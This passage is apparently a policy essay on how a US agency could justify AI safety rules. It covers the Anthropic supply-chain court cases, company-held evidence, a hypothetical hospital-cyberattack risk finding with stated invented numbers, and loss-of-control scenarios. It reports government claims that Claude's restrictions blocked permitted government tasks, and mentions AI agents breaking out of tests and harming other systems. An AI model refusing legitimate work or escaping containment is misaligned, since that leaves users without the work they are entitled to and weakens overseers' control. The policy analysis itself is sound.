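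The other statute is broader. In the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department had "ample support" for its conclusion. Restrictions that Anthropic builds into Claude had repeatedly stopped it from doing tasks for government users. Katsas held that a company can "manipulate" a product without any bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the panel had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law.

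The different wording explains much of the split, but the courts also weighed similar facts differently. Lin examined refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and noted that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. The D.C. Circuit majority said it owed the department "more deference" on national security, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a trade group that supported Anthropic in the case.

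Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that the statute covers deceptive and subversive acts and that Anthropic had been open about its restrictions. Her reading fits the words around "manipulate," which include "sabotage" and "maliciously," while the majority's fits the phrase "any person." On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample. The petition was still pending in November.

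### Why the ruling says little about a public safety rule

The government was deciding what to buy, and even Lin accepted that the department could choose another supplier. The statute that the D.C. Circuit applied requires a written determination that exclusion is necessary to reduce a supply-chain risk, but it sets no minimum for that risk. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts that when the court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against having judges manage military procurement during a war. A public safety rule would also bind developers that sell nothing to the government, so judges would have much less reason to defer.

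The two kinds of finding also need nearly opposite evidence. The department saw Claude as a risk to the military because its built-in restrictions would make it do too little. A safety regulator assessing bioweapons or cyberattacks would worry that a model might do too much, and would count those same restrictions as safeguards.

At oral argument, Katsas called the model "still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it a "fundamental black box," according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Every frontier model is hard to predict, so a regulator couldn't use these general remarks to show which ones are dangerous or how large the danger is.

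### Evidence that companies hold

AI companies hold much of the evidence an agency would need. In November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers speed up their work.

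The reason is plausible, but readers of the public version can't check whether the hidden evidence supports METR's estimate. They have to trust METR, which depended on Anthropic's cooperation. A regulator with legal power to demand records would not need Anthropic's permission, but it would have trouble using records in a rule if it had to keep them secret.

The D.C. Circuit dealt with a similar problem in American Radio Relay League v. FCC (2008). The Federal Communications Commission had relied on staff studies for a rule about radio interference but published them with parts blacked out. The court held that the commission had to let the public comment on the hidden parts too. A court might give more protection to a company's trade secrets than to the government's own studies, but an agency that based an AI rule on evidence its opponents could not examine would invite the same objection.

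An agency could show the full records to opposing lawyers and experts under a confidentiality order, and publish totals that don't reveal any one company's methods. To assess capability, it could run its own tests and publish how it ran them, which would avoid much of the confidentiality problem. But tests can't measure how many customers tried to misuse a model, so the agency would still need company logs to estimate exposure.

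### A hypothetical finding on cyberattacks

Suppose Congress let an agency require safeguards on frontier models if it found, on substantial evidence, that the models posed a significant risk to hospitals and other essential services and that the safeguards would reduce it. A finding might read like this, with invented numbers:

> AI models that can break into an ordinary company network without human direction pose a significant risk to hospitals. The agency estimates that criminals' use of these models causes 30 additional hospital shutdowns a year, with a plausible range of 6 to 60. Requiring developers to verify customers, monitor accounts and block attacks would prevent 6 to 18 of those 30 shutdowns.

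The agency could reach those figures through the four steps:

1. **Hazard identification.** The agency cites tests in which agents took over simulated company networks, and the 2026 incidents in which agents broke into real ones. It defines the hazard as an ability, so the finding also covers new models that have it.
2. **Dose-response assessment.** The agency hires teams to attack copies of hospital networks while defenders try to stop them, and gives AI to half the teams at random. Attacks succeed 2% of the time without AI and 4% with it.
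3. **Exposure assessment.** Hospital incident reports, police investigations and developers' account records suggest that criminals make 3,000 serious attempts a year against 6,000 hospitals, half of them with AI.
4. **Risk characterization.** Without AI, 2% of 3,000 attempts would succeed, causing 60 shutdowns. With AI in half the attempts, there are 30 successes from the unaided half and 60 from the other, or 90 in all. The average hospital's yearly chance of a shutdown rises from 1% to 1.5%.

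The low estimate of 6 additional shutdowns assumes that criminals use AI in only a tenth of attempts, while the high estimate of 60 assumes that AI raises the success rate to 6%. An agency could publish both estimates without relying on a worst case, which should satisfy the 2025 science order.

The second step would be expensive. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 2% and 4%, the agency would need about 1,100 attempts in each group. It could run AI agents that many times fairly cheaply, but the comparison group needs human attackers. Without such a trial, the agency would have to use expert estimates, like those in SaferAI's ransomware model, and industry would challenge them as guesses.

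### Industry's objections and the likely weak point

Developers would probably object to a single finding for many different models, citing OSHA's failed rule for 428 substances. The agency could answer that it is regulating one ability, much as OSHA regulated infected needles in every kind of clinic. The rule would not cover a developer whose model was shown by the agency's test to lack that ability.

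They could also argue that AI helps hospitals find and repair security weaknesses. This objection is serious because an agency can lose in court by ignoring an important part of the problem. The agency would have to estimate how many shutdowns AI prevents and make sure its safeguards did not lock out hospitals' security staff.

Challengers could also argue that cheaper remedies are available, as challengers did against OSHA's emergency asbestos limit. The agency should therefore estimate how many shutdowns hospitals could prevent by installing security updates, and count only the rest in favor of its rule.

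The evidence would also be old by the time the rule took effect. The Government Accountability Office found that OSHA standards issued between 1981 and 2010 took more than seven years on average to complete. At the pace AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete would double about 18 times in seven years. The trend is unlikely to continue that steadily for so long, but a finding based on today's models would probably understate the hazard. More seriously, safeguards tested on today's models might not work on later ones.

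The weakest part of the finding is probably the claim that the rule would help. In the example, safeguards deny AI to criminals in 60% of the attempts that would have used it, which prevents 18 shutdowns. If two thirds of those criminals switch to an equally capable model that anyone can download, the rule prevents only 6. Downloadable models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so many criminals might not have to wait long for an equally capable one.

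The agency could reply that a delay of several months gives hospitals time to prepare. It would need evidence that hospitals use the time, but many are slow to install updates. It could also apply the rule to open releases, but that would not affect models that people have already downloaded or that foreign developers publish. A court could therefore accept that AI-enabled attacks are a significant risk and still strike down the rule.

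### A finding on loss of control

A finding that AI systems may escape human control altogether would face difficulty much earlier. There is no recorded case of operators being unable to stop their agents, so an assessor has no rate of past escapes to start from. Under Justice Powell's view in Benzene, the agency might still be able to rely on expert testimony. But experts disagree widely about the most extreme outcomes, and judges would want to know why the agency believed one group over another.

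An agency would have a better chance with a narrower finding, such as that AI agents sometimes break out of tests and damage other people's computer systems. It could count the incidents and trace how each one happened, much as OSHA did with machines that start during repairs. The remedy could be simple, such as requiring a second, independent barrier between the agents and the internet.

This rule would also avoid the main weakness of the hospital rule, because it would control what a developer's own agents do during tests, and criminals could not undo its benefits by switching models. The agency would have difficulty showing that the risk is significant, because the known harm is stolen credentials and compromised systems, with no deaths. It would have to argue that the same failure could be much worse with a more capable agent, which would mean predicting the behavior of models it can't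 yet test.

### Other ways to write the statute

Congress could reduce the burden of proof by choosing a different kind of law. *Leashes, not guardrails*, a 2025 paper by Coglianese and Crum, argues against fixed rules on how to design AI or what results it must achieve. Its reasoning is that such rules require a regulator to know in advance what is safe, and AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for that. The paper favors management-based regulation, which requires companies to identify their own risks, plan how to control them and have people monitor the AI throughout development and use. OSHA has regulated chemical plants in roughly this way since 1992.

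The approach suits a technology that developers understand better than regulators do, but it depends on people supervising properly. Coglianese and Crum describe a self-driving test car that killed a woman in Arizona in 2018 while its human supervisor was allegedly watching television. A regulator would have to inspect how a company's plans work in practice. Under a significant-risk statute, it would also have to find a significant risk before it could require the plans.

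Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers as entities in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). A company might come under the law once it spent, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The law could then cover the company's security, internal models and research as well as its products. Such a law would have covered the unreleased prototype in the Hugging Face attack. Spending is easier to verify than capability, but the law would not reach a small company that removed the safeguards from a powerful open model.

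A third possibility is to require companies to provide evidence before restricting what they do. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act, EPA can order companies to test a chemical that may present an unreasonable risk, but it has to find that the chemical does present one before restricting it. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit held that EPA needs only a more-than-theoretical basis for suspicion to require tests. The evidence about AI-enabled cyberattacks would already meet a standard like that. A similar AI law could require incident reports, records of detected misuse and access for government testers, which would supply much of what the hospital finding lacks. These requirements would also do relatively little damage if the danger turned out to be small.

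Congress could also write the trigger into the statute and require no finding. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin introduced in July 2026, does something like this. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes duties that depend on the size of the developer, including risk-management frameworks, independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk. The bill therefore combines parts of the other three approaches. A developer could still argue that the law did not cover it, but it could not avoid these duties by showing that an agency had failed to prove a significant risk. But Congress would have to update the trigger as the industry changed.

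Whichever law Congress chose, Congress would have to decide who assesses the risk and who decides what to do about it. Miranda Bogen argues in *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* that these jobs should be separate. A developer's choice of test can determine in advance whether a model looks fit for release, which makes a commercial decision look like a scientific one. Separating the jobs forces companies and officials to say openly how much risk they are willing to impose on the public. In the hospital example, the assessors would report the estimate of 30 shutdowns and its range, and someone else would have to defend the judgment that 30 is too many. In the Anthropic case, by contrast, Michael assessed the company's risk while negotiating with it.

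Bogen does not expect better measurement to end disputes about policy. She cites the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, who feared that ever more refined numbers would become a permanent excuse for delay. Evidence-gathering laws are especially vulnerable to such delay, because a company can always ask for one more study. Congress could limit it by setting a deadline for the agency to act or explain why it has not.

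The law professor Margot Kaminski argues in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023) that risk regulation works best for harms that an assessor can count and average over a population. It usually assumes that people will use the technology, and tries to make it safer. It tends to neglect harms that are hard to measure, such as unfair treatment or loss of privacy, and often gives the people affected no right to challenge a decision or obtain compensation.

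The hospital rule would require developers to check customers' identities and monitor their accounts, and some developers would wrongly block people such as security researchers. The agency's estimate counts only shutdowns, so it would omit those people. Congress could give them a right to appeal, but nothing in the four steps would prompt it to do so.
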